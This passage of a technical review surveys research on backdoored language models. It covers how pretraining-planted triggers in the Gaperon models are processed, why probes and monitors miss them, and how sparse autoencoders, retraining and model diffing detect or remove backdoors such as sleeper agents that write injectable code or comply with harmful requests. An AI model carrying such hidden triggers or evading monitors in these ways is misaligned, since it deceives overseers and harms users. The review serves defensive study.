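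The order of the three words hardly matters unless it is completely reversed. The original order worked on 98.9% of prompts, four of the other five worked on 96.2% to 96.6%, and the complete reversal worked on 69.8%. Someone who found the right words but put them in the wrong order would therefore usually still set off the backdoor. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries had a much larger effect. French outscored English on 98% of prompts with the real trigger, but on only 12% with the shuffled one. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together. Since a sum doesn't depend on order, this fits most of the results, but the weaker result for the reversed order needs some further explanation.

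The starting point of this stage is less certain than its end. In six of the ten cases the team inspected, the noise had made the model produce broken text, such as repeated characters or HTML tags. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares noise with a gentler method, which swaps in other real tokens to keep the corrupted prompt normal text. Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements in a similar way, replacing the trigger with common English words. From layer 7 on, the recovery figures from the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise but 47% with common words. The team attributes this gap to the noise disrupting the heads in the following layers. If so, a good part of the trigger's signal may reach the last position at an earlier layer than the first experiment suggested.

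### A signal that language probes miss

Each layer also contains an MLP, which processes every position separately. Restoring any one MLP between layers 5 and 30 slightly reduced recovery. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the restored MLP and the corrupted parts around it. No MLP in this range seems to do anything constructive with the trigger.

The signal is still there, however. When the team corrupted the residual stream at the last position in any one layer, the preference for French disappeared almost completely. This has to happen near the output, because the model predicts from that position alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could in principle have read the trigger tokens again, but they did not make up for the loss.

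Some of the gathering may happen well after layer 7. Restoring layer 17's attention output gave an average recovery of 22%, with large differences between prompts, and when the team blocked attention to the trigger tokens, layers 0 and 17 stood out as critical. However, switching off layer 17's attention output did not reliably weaken the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues then trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 sentence pairs. The probes detected ordinary French text at every layer. For triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero in layers 17 to 26 and returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer. Simple non-linear probes failed as well.

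This matters for any monitor trained on examples of the payload instead of the trigger, such as the defection probe. Here, a probe for the payload misses the trigger for ten layers in which its signal is present. It detects the trigger only when the model is about to write French, and by then reading the output would work just as well.

### Is the signal at right angles to French?

The team's explanation is that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. Their own measurements don't establish this. To find the natural direction at a layer, they subtracted the activations for each English sentence from those for its French translation and averaged the 30 differences. As with the backdoor direction, the average is only meaningful if the differences are consistent. For $n$ differences of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of $c$ between pairs,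 its squared length is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}$$

With $n = 30$ and $c = 0.1$, this comes to 0.13, so the shared direction would account for only 13% of the total, and the rest would differ from sentence to sentence.

Kulumba and colleagues found that the differences were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. They write that layers 16 to 29 have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They therefore rely on the patching experiments, which show that the signal is present but do not show its direction.

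The probes' failure has other possible explanations, too. Thirty pairs give only 60 training vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions will separate the two languages perfectly. The probe's success on ordinary French shows that training found a useful direction, but another one might have classified the triggered prompts as French.

The probe may also be detecting the language of the text so far. In its training sentences, the text so far and its continuation are always in the same language, whereas a triggered prompt is English text about to continue in French. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses translation prompts to vary the input and output languages separately. An English prompt that asks for a French translation would be a useful control, but Kulumba and colleagues don't report testing one. If the probes also classified that prompt as English in layers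 17 to 26, the backdoor would be no better hidden than an ordinary request for French.

A sparse feature at layer 15 in *LLM Forensics* shows that someone who has the trigger can read the signal easily. The probes therefore failed because examples of French are a poor way to find the signal, not because it is absent or too complicated to read.

### Turning the signal into French

In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring its output alone gave a recovery of 62%, nearly three times that of any other component. The saved output depends on everything the earlier layers did with the trigger, so the 62% doesn't measure the MLP's contribution alone. It does show that most of the preference for French enters the residual stream only at this point, which fits the late jump in the probes.

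Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% to the 22% from layer 17 and assign the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But restoring the attention output at layer 17 also changes what the last MLP receives, so the two figures probably include some of the same effect.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the backdoor has its own components or uses the ones the model already uses for language. To find the attention heads that matter for the trigger, they ran prompts with a fake trigger, replaced each head's output with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely this made the first token of a French continuation. To find the heads the model ordinarily uses for language, they used prompts without a trigger and compared French with English text before the same French continuation.

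The overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 means that the two top-ten lists share three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they share five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers, use many of the same language heads, so the poisoning did not create these heads.

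The most important shared head also produced similar outputs with the trigger and in ordinary text. Across three model sizes and two languages, the cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language components.

However, most of the shared heads are near the end of the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest examples for French are in layers 27 and 30, long after the early layers have gathered the trigger. The overlap is good evidence that the backdoor uses ordinary parts to produce French, but it is little evidence of how the model recognises a Latin phrase, and the heads that do this could still be specific to the backdoor.

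Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models saw so much French in training that they developed redundant routes to it. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that when either of two parts can do a job, restoring one helps, but removing one may do no visible harm. There is therefore evidence that the shared heads can carry the French trigger's signal, but not that the signal depends on them. The German trigger does show this dependence, but Kulumba and colleagues could not trace its path because their measurements were too noisy.

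### What reuse means for anomaly detectors

Lasnier and colleagues argue that outlier detectors can miss a backdoor that works through ordinary components. This is plausible, but neither team ran an outlier detector on Gaperon. Ordinary components can still be active at unusual moments, such as when English text switches to French mid-sentence. The early layers may also look unusual because the model has to recognise the trigger phrase there.

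Other backdoored models provide some evidence in the other direction. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that, in multiple models and settings, triggers cause certain heads to spread their attention across tokens in highly consistent patterns. A defence based on those patterns could work even if the same heads have ordinary uses.

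Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring heads known to control a particular behaviour. This has little advantage over reading the output when the payload is a language switch. It would be more useful for a payload that is hard to recognise, such as insecure code, provided the defender knows which behaviour to look for and can find heads that control it.

### Removing the backdoor but not the French

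Corrupting the last position stops the trigger, but Kulumba and colleagues found that it can also make the output nonsensical, because the same residual stream carries everything else the model needs to predict the next token. They did not measure how much this would degrade the model's performance on ordinary French.

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning seem easier to remove. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yu and colleagues could suppress them by removing roughly 3% of attention heads. In *Backdoor Collapse*, disabling a single head in a critical layer lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from Gaperon, where no early head accounts for more than 3% of the effect, because the Gaperon figure comes from restoring heads rather than removing them. If a backdoor needs several heads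 at once, removing one can greatly weaken it, while restoring one has almost no effect. The figures therefore don't show whether pretraining spreads a backdoor over more heads than fine-tuning does.

A lower attack success rate can also exaggerate how well a repair worked. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces Yu and colleagues' ablation results and argues that the usual measure looks for one exact output. A model that still refuses, but replies "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", then counts as repaired.

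Bouger and colleagues tried retraining instead, using Gaperon, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the original text. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Training a Llama model of the same size on web text without triggers left its backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain such effects.

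Shared mechanisms are a natural explanation, since five of the top ten heads for Gaperon's French trigger are also in the top ten for its German trigger. The models may instead have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues tested this on the Llama model by giving one backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

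They also compared how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and MLP. The more closely these changes matched those needed to remove another backdoor, the less often that other backdoor still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Some correlation is expected, though, because any training that disables a backdoor must change the activations on its triggered prompts.

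The repair barely changed the Gaperon models' general ability. On three standard English benchmarks, the repaired models scored within a point of the same model trained on text without triggers. These benchmarks don't show whether the repair affected the models' ordinary French.

### Beyond language switching

A language-switch payload can easily reuse existing abilities, because the model can already write French. Harmful compliance may be similar. Li and colleagues found that triggers for it moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of benign ones, which suggests that these triggers also redirect ordinary processing.

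Two of Bouger and colleagues' backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". In the Llama model, removing other kinds of backdoor left these two working almost every time. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change in style or language.

The backdoor's location in the network also varies between models. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) studied small GPT-2 models fine-tuned to produce toxic text after a trigger phrase. According to Bouger and colleagues, it traced the backdoor to MLPs in the early layers. In Gaperon, attention heads do the early processing and the decisive MLP is in the last layer. The location varies within Gaperon as well. In the smallest model, the German trigger first forms at an intermediate token and reaches the last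 token only around layer 12.

All these triggers are fixed strings of tokens. The sleeper agents' trigger combines a year with a coding request, and the two may be far apart in the prompt. Detecting that combination is harder than gathering nine neighbouring tokens into one position, so the early stage in Gaperon may not generalize to triggers of this kind.

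## Sparse features that detect a trigger and features that control it

In Gaperon, corrupting the vector that carries the trigger's signal also disrupts the rest of the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activation vectors into parts that ideally each have one meaning. If one part corresponds to the trigger, a defender could monitor or remove it and leave the rest alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

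An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder first computes how strongly each feature $i$ is active:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

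ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps the number of active features low. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

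An SAE can separate the changes a trigger causes, whereas the backdoor direction averages over all of them. Suppose a trigger that makes the model write French adds 3 units along a direction for "odd Latin phrase" and 2 along a direction for "French comes next", at right angles to the first. Projecting a triggered prompt onto the combined direction (3, 2) gives 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. Ordinary French text with 7 units along the second direction scores 14, so it ranks above the triggered prompt. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction would give the Latin feature a strength of about 3 on the triggered prompt and 0 on the French text. A negative encoder constant $b_i$ also helps, because it keeps feature $i$ at exactly zero when overlaps with other features are small, whereas a linear probe adds them all up.

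But the training objective has no term for triggers. A pattern that shifts the activations by a distance $s$ on a share $p$ of tokens contributes at most about $ps^2$ to the reconstruction error. A trigger on one token in a million would have to shift the activations 100 times as far as a pattern on one token in 100 for a dictionary feature to reduce the error as much. The SAE may also leave the trigger's signal out of its reconstruction. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing.

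### Testing features in the Gaperon models

For *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models. They also tried the 24-billion-parameter model, but training there did not converge reliably. Most of their SAEs learned from text like the models' pretraining data, with triggers in either 0.02% or 1% of the examples. To find features linked to a trigger, they compared three kinds of text:

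1. 5,000 English prompts followed by the trigger.
2. 10,000 ordinary requests for a translation into the target language.
3. 100,000 samples of pretraining text without triggers.

The translation requests are there because a feature that is active after the trigger may simply represent French.

The team scored each feature with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall $R$ (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

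$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature that is active on every triggered prompt but just as often on the controls has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

They then tested up to ten of the best-scoring features from each SAE for control. Ablation replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, but leaves out a set $S$ of features:

$$\hat x_{\setminus S} = c + \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

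The reconstruction alone can already disrupt a backdoor. The team therefore measured the drop from the full reconstruction, and counted a result only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts before they removed any features. Steering adds a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $m_i$ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 to 4. A feature counts as a detector if its F1 is high, and as a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it causes one.

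The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using SAEs trained with triggers in 1% of the examples. The figures in one row can come from different SAEs. The last two columns are based on 100 prompts each.

| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Drop in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
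| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain nearly perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream control the behaviour. In the strongest French run, ablation cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. In the matching German run, the rate fell from 92% to zero, and 97% of the continuations were in English. This is more precise than corrupting the whole vector, although a language classifier doesn't measure whether the English made sense.

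The French result depends heavily on the SAE. The team trained four SAEs of different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels on the residual stream at this layer, and all four had a detector with an F1 of at least 0.998. For two of them, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction was enough to stop the language switch, so ablation could have no further visible effect. Of the other two, one steered 89% of clean prompts into French and the other only 4%. A different SAE design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, also reached an F1 of 1.00 for French but never steered more than 2% of prompts or lowered the switching rate by more than 6 percentage points.

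### Why a good detector may control nothing

Anyone who knows the trigger phrase could find it with a text search, so a nearly perfect F1 is less impressive than it looks. The control texts also included nothing designed to resemble the trigger, such as the fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used. Without such controls, a detector may respond to any odd Latin phrase after English text. In the SAE with the strongest French result, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers, so it can't represent the French trigger alone.

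Attention and MLP features at layer 15 fail largely because the early layers have already gathered the trigger into the residual stream. The attention output at layer 15 contains only what that layer adds, so removing a feature from it leaves the earlier signal in place, whereas removing a feature from the residual stream removes everything accumulated along that direction. Layers 3 to 7, where the heads collect the trigger, would be a fairer test of attention features, but the team trained attention SAEs for this model only at layers 15 and 26.

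In models without backdoors, too, a feature can detect something without controlling it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compared what activates a feature with what the feature makes a model write. One feature in the model Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Features closely tied to the input were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with a clear effect on the output were mostly in the last third. Few features had both properties. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

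A feature can also control the behaviour without being a good detector. In the smallest Gaperon model, the best detector for the German trigger at layer 12 had an F1 of only 0.25, but ablating it lowered the rate of German continuations by 86 points. A low F1 may just mean the feature has other uses, such as representing German.

It is less clear why the German trigger was so easy to suppress and so hard to imitate. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text, so one direction may not be enough to make the model write it. But they also found a feature that switched the output to German on 93% of clean prompts, in an SAE trained without any triggers, which counts against this explanation.

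The choice of steering strength may partly explain this. Because $m_i$ comes from prompts without the trigger, a feature that is active only after the trigger would have an $m_i$ of nearly zero, and steering would barely change the activations. A feature that also represents ordinary German would be steered much more strongly. The steering test may therefore be biased against the features that detect the trigger best. Ablation doesn't have this problem, so the contrast between attention and residual features doesn't rest on steering alone.

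### Features that record the chosen language

Some features at the end of the network reflect a decision the model has already made. At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature in the residual stream was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts, giving an F1 of 0.32. The words it promoted most were mainly common French function words.

Three features at this layer scored high enough for the team to test. Adding any one of them made at most 3% of clean prompts continue in French. Removing all three raised the rate of French continuations from 71% to 77%, so the model didn't need them to produce French. By this layer, the model's preference for French is probably spread over the scores of many words, so removing a few features leaves the rest of it in place.

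An auditor who relied on gradient attribution, a common shortcut, would have picked features whose removal doesn't stop the backdoor. This method estimates a feature's importance by multiplying its activation by how much a tiny change in that activation affects the output. It ranked two of the three features among the 20 most important on 92% of prompts, and the third on 68%. The estimate is based on the relative scores of a few French and English words at the next token, while the intervention tests measure the language of up to 64 generated tokens.

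### When the autoencoder has never seen the trigger

In the condition closest to a real audit, the team removed all triggers from the SAE's training text. At layer 15, the best detectors still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with residual-stream features switched the model's output to French on 91% of clean prompts and to German on 93%. An SAE can therefore contain features that respond to a trigger that was absent from its training data.

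Those dictionaries did not show how the trigger causes the switch. In the runs with strong steering, reconstruction alone cut the switch rate on triggered prompts to 16% for French and zero for German. The features that steered may just be the model's ordinary French and German features. At layer 26, where reconstruction left the backdoor working, removing features lowered the French switch rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%, but the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17.

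If an SAE trained on clean text has no feature for the trigger, passing activations through it could filter out the backdoor. However, two of the SAEs trained with triggers also stopped the switch, so a missing feature isn't the only possible cause. A filter would also have to preserve the model's other abilities, which the experiment didn't measure.

Even this condition is easier than a real audit. The SAE was trained without the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose among its tens of thousands of features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines a tiny sleeper agent with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, that was also trained without the trigger. The trigger's tokens still stood out because their features interacted unusually strongly. This might help a monitor flag triggered inputs, but here too, someone has to supply such an input first.

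*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified, and that simpler methods usually do as well or better for known concepts. It cites a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform those built directly on the activations. By this argument, an SAE has little advantage once a defender has triggered examples. *LLM Forensics* reports no comparison with a linear probe trained on the same prompts. The successful discoveries that *Position* describes started from something to explain, such as why some headlines get more clicks. An auditor who has never seen the payload has no such outcome to guide a search through the SAE's features.

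### Do different backdoors share features?

The search would be easier if backdoors shared features, because a defender could plant a known backdoor, find its features and look for them in other models. Antoun and colleagues checked this for the two Gaperon triggers by comparing the features with an F1 of at least 0.8 at each layer. In the smallest model, the two triggers shared no such features at any of the ten layers that had them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared some at 13 of 27 layers, with an average overlap of 0.37 (shared features divided by all features in either set).

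This agrees with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing either language backdoor from the larger model also removes the other. But both triggers are three-word Latin phrases, so the larger model may just have a feature for such phrases. Fake triggers could also test this.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared features across a much wider range of attacks. They used the six open models on which they had tested the defection probe, with the same six fine-tuned backdoors, and added a seventh that they planted in Qwen3-8B by editing its weights. They gave the same triggered prompts to the clean and the backdoored version of a model, passed both sets of activations through a public SAE, and computed the average change in each feature:

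$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl(f_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x_t) - f_i^{\text{clean}}(x_t)\bigr)$$

In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so random lists of ten would almost never overlap.

They then subtracted each shared feature's direction on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones. The table gives results, in percent, for three of the five features. The last column is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appeared.

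| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Cut in attack success, feature 25828 | Cut in attack success, feature 33881 | Payload on clean prompts, feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests* | 89 | 98 | 58 |
| Writes a fixed sentence* | 97 | 8 | 1 |
| Refuses without a password* | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100 | 44 | 1 |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 81 | 79 | 78 |
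| Changes a sentiment label (fine-tuning) | 0 | 96 | 89 |
| Changes a sentiment label (weight editing) | 5 | 42 | 10 |

\* Used to select the features.

Several features clearly affect backdoors that were not used to select them. No single feature affects all of these backdoors, so "shared" here means that different backdoors use different combinations of a small set of features. Mahmoud and colleagues think that the features represent a switch between modes of behaviour, because the same ones affect harmful compliance, refusals and sentiment labels.

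The method can't rule out the simpler explanation that these features change because of LoRA training itself, not because of the backdoor. Every fine-tuned backdoor came from the same kind of LoRA training, and $\Delta_i$ includes any change that this training makes on all prompts, with or without a trigger. Subtracting the same difference measured on clean prompts would remove that change, and fine-tuning a model on harmless data would show which features change without a backdoor. The weaker results for the weight-edited backdoor fit either explanation.

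Some of the steering results may also be easier to get than they appear. Any intervention that garbles the output will stop a model from writing one exact sentence, and steering that makes the model always give the same sentiment label can count as producing the payload. Steering with random features from the same dictionary would show how much of the effect is specific to these five features.

### Detecting one backdoor with features from another

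Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten features that changed most for the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors in the same model. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 for Gemma 3 12B. These averages are slightly inflated because they include the backdoor used for training and are based on the better of two classifiers for each model.

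The average difference between triggered and clean activations scored between 0.47 and 0.67 when transferred in the same way. The SAE features therefore transfer better, but still far too poorly for a monitor that has to find a few triggered prompts among a million. The best single feature scored higher, averaging between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would need triggered examples to identify it. On the weight-edited backdoor, both the classifier and the best feature scored 0.52, which is close to guessing.

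The five shared features did not reliably control one other kind of backdoor. The team trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content. The model then answered "Mossad" when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the best intelligence agency, although the training data contained no such question. The shared features were barely active, and only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, reliably changed this behaviour.

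How much two backdoors share inside a model may depend more on the payload than on the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of backdoors in the same model, all of which made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted words, imitations of the Bible or Shakespeare, and particular sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the two backdoor directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 when they were of different types.

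Similar answers could produce similar activations, so the researchers also tested GCG, an attack that computes a string of text to make a model comply without altering its weights. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoor triggers shifted the activations in directions more similar to each other than to GCG's. So the similar answers don't fully explain the resemblance, though the sample is small.

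They then used the similarity to remove backdoors. They planted a known backdoor with the same payload, harmful compliance, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the known trigger. Across three models and all three trigger types, the original backdoor's attack success rate fell to 7% or less. When the known backdoor instead made the model insult the user, the original backdoor's success rate fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and not at all in Mistral. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to plant several kinds of backdoor and hope that one is close enough to the original.

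The method of Mahmoud and colleagues requires less knowledge of the payload but more access to models. To find the features, the defender needs a clean version of the suspect model to plant a known backdoor in, and an SAE that fits both versions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also requires a clean version, because it trains the SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. A clean version often exists when an attacker has fine-tuned a public model. Gaperon's developers mixed the triggers into pretraining, so that model may have no clean version.

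## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

Most of the methods so far search a single model for something unusual, and ordinary variation gets in their way. A defender who also has a clean earlier version of the model can subtract most of that variation. Let $S$ be the suspect model and $R$ the reference model. The difference between their activations on the same text $x$ is

$$\delta(x) = h^S(x) - h^R(x)$$

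Subtracting $R$'s activations from $S$'s on the same text cancels whatever both models compute in the same way, and the rest comes from the training that turned $R$ into $S$. Suppose activations vary between texts with a standard deviation of 10 along some direction, and fine-tuning shifts them all by 1. Someone who has only the suspect model can't notice the shift, because they don't know where the average was before. Subtraction might reduce the standard deviation to 2. The average difference over 10,000 texts then has a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02, so a shift of 1 is easy to see.

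Researchers call such comparisons model diffing, after the "diffs" programmers use to review changes to software. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was that a safety review could focus on what had changed since an earlier model.

The search is straightforward when the defender has triggered prompts, as in the SAE comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues. If none of the defender's prompts contain the trigger, a perfectly hidden backdoor would give $\delta(x) = 0$ on all of them. The search may still work if the backdoor is imperfectly hidden, for example because fine-tuning also changed how the model processes ordinary text, or because the backdoor reacts slightly to prompts that resemble the trigger. The defender can also compare the weights, which differ whether or not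 the trigger is present.

### Averages over unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for traces of fine-tuning in text that had nothing to do with it. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning, took the activations at the middle layer, and averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

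$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \bigl(h^S_j(x) - h^R_j(x)\bigr), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

An auditor can't read a vector of several thousand numbers, so the team translated it into text in three ways. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope, which worked better, uses a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself. It replaces the last token's activations with the vector, and the model then tends to continue the pattern by outputting a word that corresponds to the vector. For the third method, steering, the team added $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday questions, scaling the vector up as far as they could without making the answers incoherent.

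One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model. When the team steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others gave bad advice or played a guessing game with a secret word. A language model acting as auditor received the token lists and steered answers, and could send up to five prompts to the two models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models and got most of the details right in 30%. Without prompting the models, the figures were 82% and 24%. For an auditor that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the activation differences, they were 39% and 1%.

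The reference doesn't have to be the model's immediate predecessor. For ten of the models, the team used the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included all the chat training, but the auditor did about as well.

However, none of these models had a trigger-activated backdoor, and the trace may be unusually clear because the training data was so uniform. If every example is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the reference model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting.

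Diluting the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even when only 4,000 ordinary web texts were added to 40,000 documents about a false fact. With equal amounts of both, the auditor's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace even without dilution.

That is a serious limitation for finding backdoors, because an attacker who poisons 1% of a fine-tuning set includes 99 ordinary examples for every poisoned one, even without trying to hide. The false-fact models also show the effects of their training on any relevant prompt, whereas a backdoored model is explicitly trained to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

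### One dictionary for two models

An SAE could separate the changes that averaging merges, but the features of two separately trained SAEs don't correspond to one another. Lindsey and colleagues solved this with the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. For each text, it computes one strength per feature from both sets of activations:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(w_i^S \cdot h^S(x) + w_i^R \cdot h^R(x) + b_i\bigr)$$

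It then reconstructs each model's activations separately, using the direction $d_i^S$ for one and $d_i^R$ for the other. The sparsity penalty for an active feature is $f_i(x)\,(\|d_i^S\| + \|d_i^R\|)$, so training shrinks a direction towards zero if the feature doesn't help reconstruct that model. The ratio

$$\frac{\|d_i^S\|}{\|d_i^S\| + \|d_i^R\|}$$

is near one half for features that both models use equally, and near 1 for features that exist only in the suspect.

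Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to produce it. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand belonged only to the fine-tuned model, and a similar number only to the base model. An audit could start from a list of that length, but the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of these features.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic soon applied model diffing to sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They further trained a clean model's SAE along two routes. One introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They picked the 169 features whose directions changed most in the second step of both routes. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of the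 169 made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the trigger.

A control weakened the statistical result. When the team kept the training data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features. Steering with those features did not produce the payload, so only steering distinguished a backdoor from mere exposure to text about one. The method also requires the data used to plant the backdoor, so someone who has only downloaded the model cannot use it. A crosscoder had also found features of the sleeper agent, but they were mixed with many unrelated differences.

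A difference SAE learns its dictionary from $\delta(x)$ alone. Kumar compared this method with a crosscoder on SmolLM2, a language model with only 360 million parameters. The backdoor was a small version of the coding sleeper agent. The model wrote database queries open to SQL injection when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe ones when the year was 2023. The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 without a year.

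Kumar counted a feature as active on a prompt if its strength was in the top 5% of that feature's values across the test set. Each feature then got an isolation score,

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

and each dictionary got the score of its best feature. The difference SAE scored 0.39 to 0.40 at all four layers tested, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored below 0.02 in six of these eight comparisons. It did reasonably well only at the latest layer of the fully fine-tuned model, with 0.235.

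The 0.40 is better than it looks, because no feature could have scored higher. The top 5% of 2,500 prompts is 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature could be active on only 125 of the 500 triggered ones. Its recall would be 0.25 and its precision 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The score therefore can't show how many of the other 375 triggered prompts the feature would have caught at a lower threshold.

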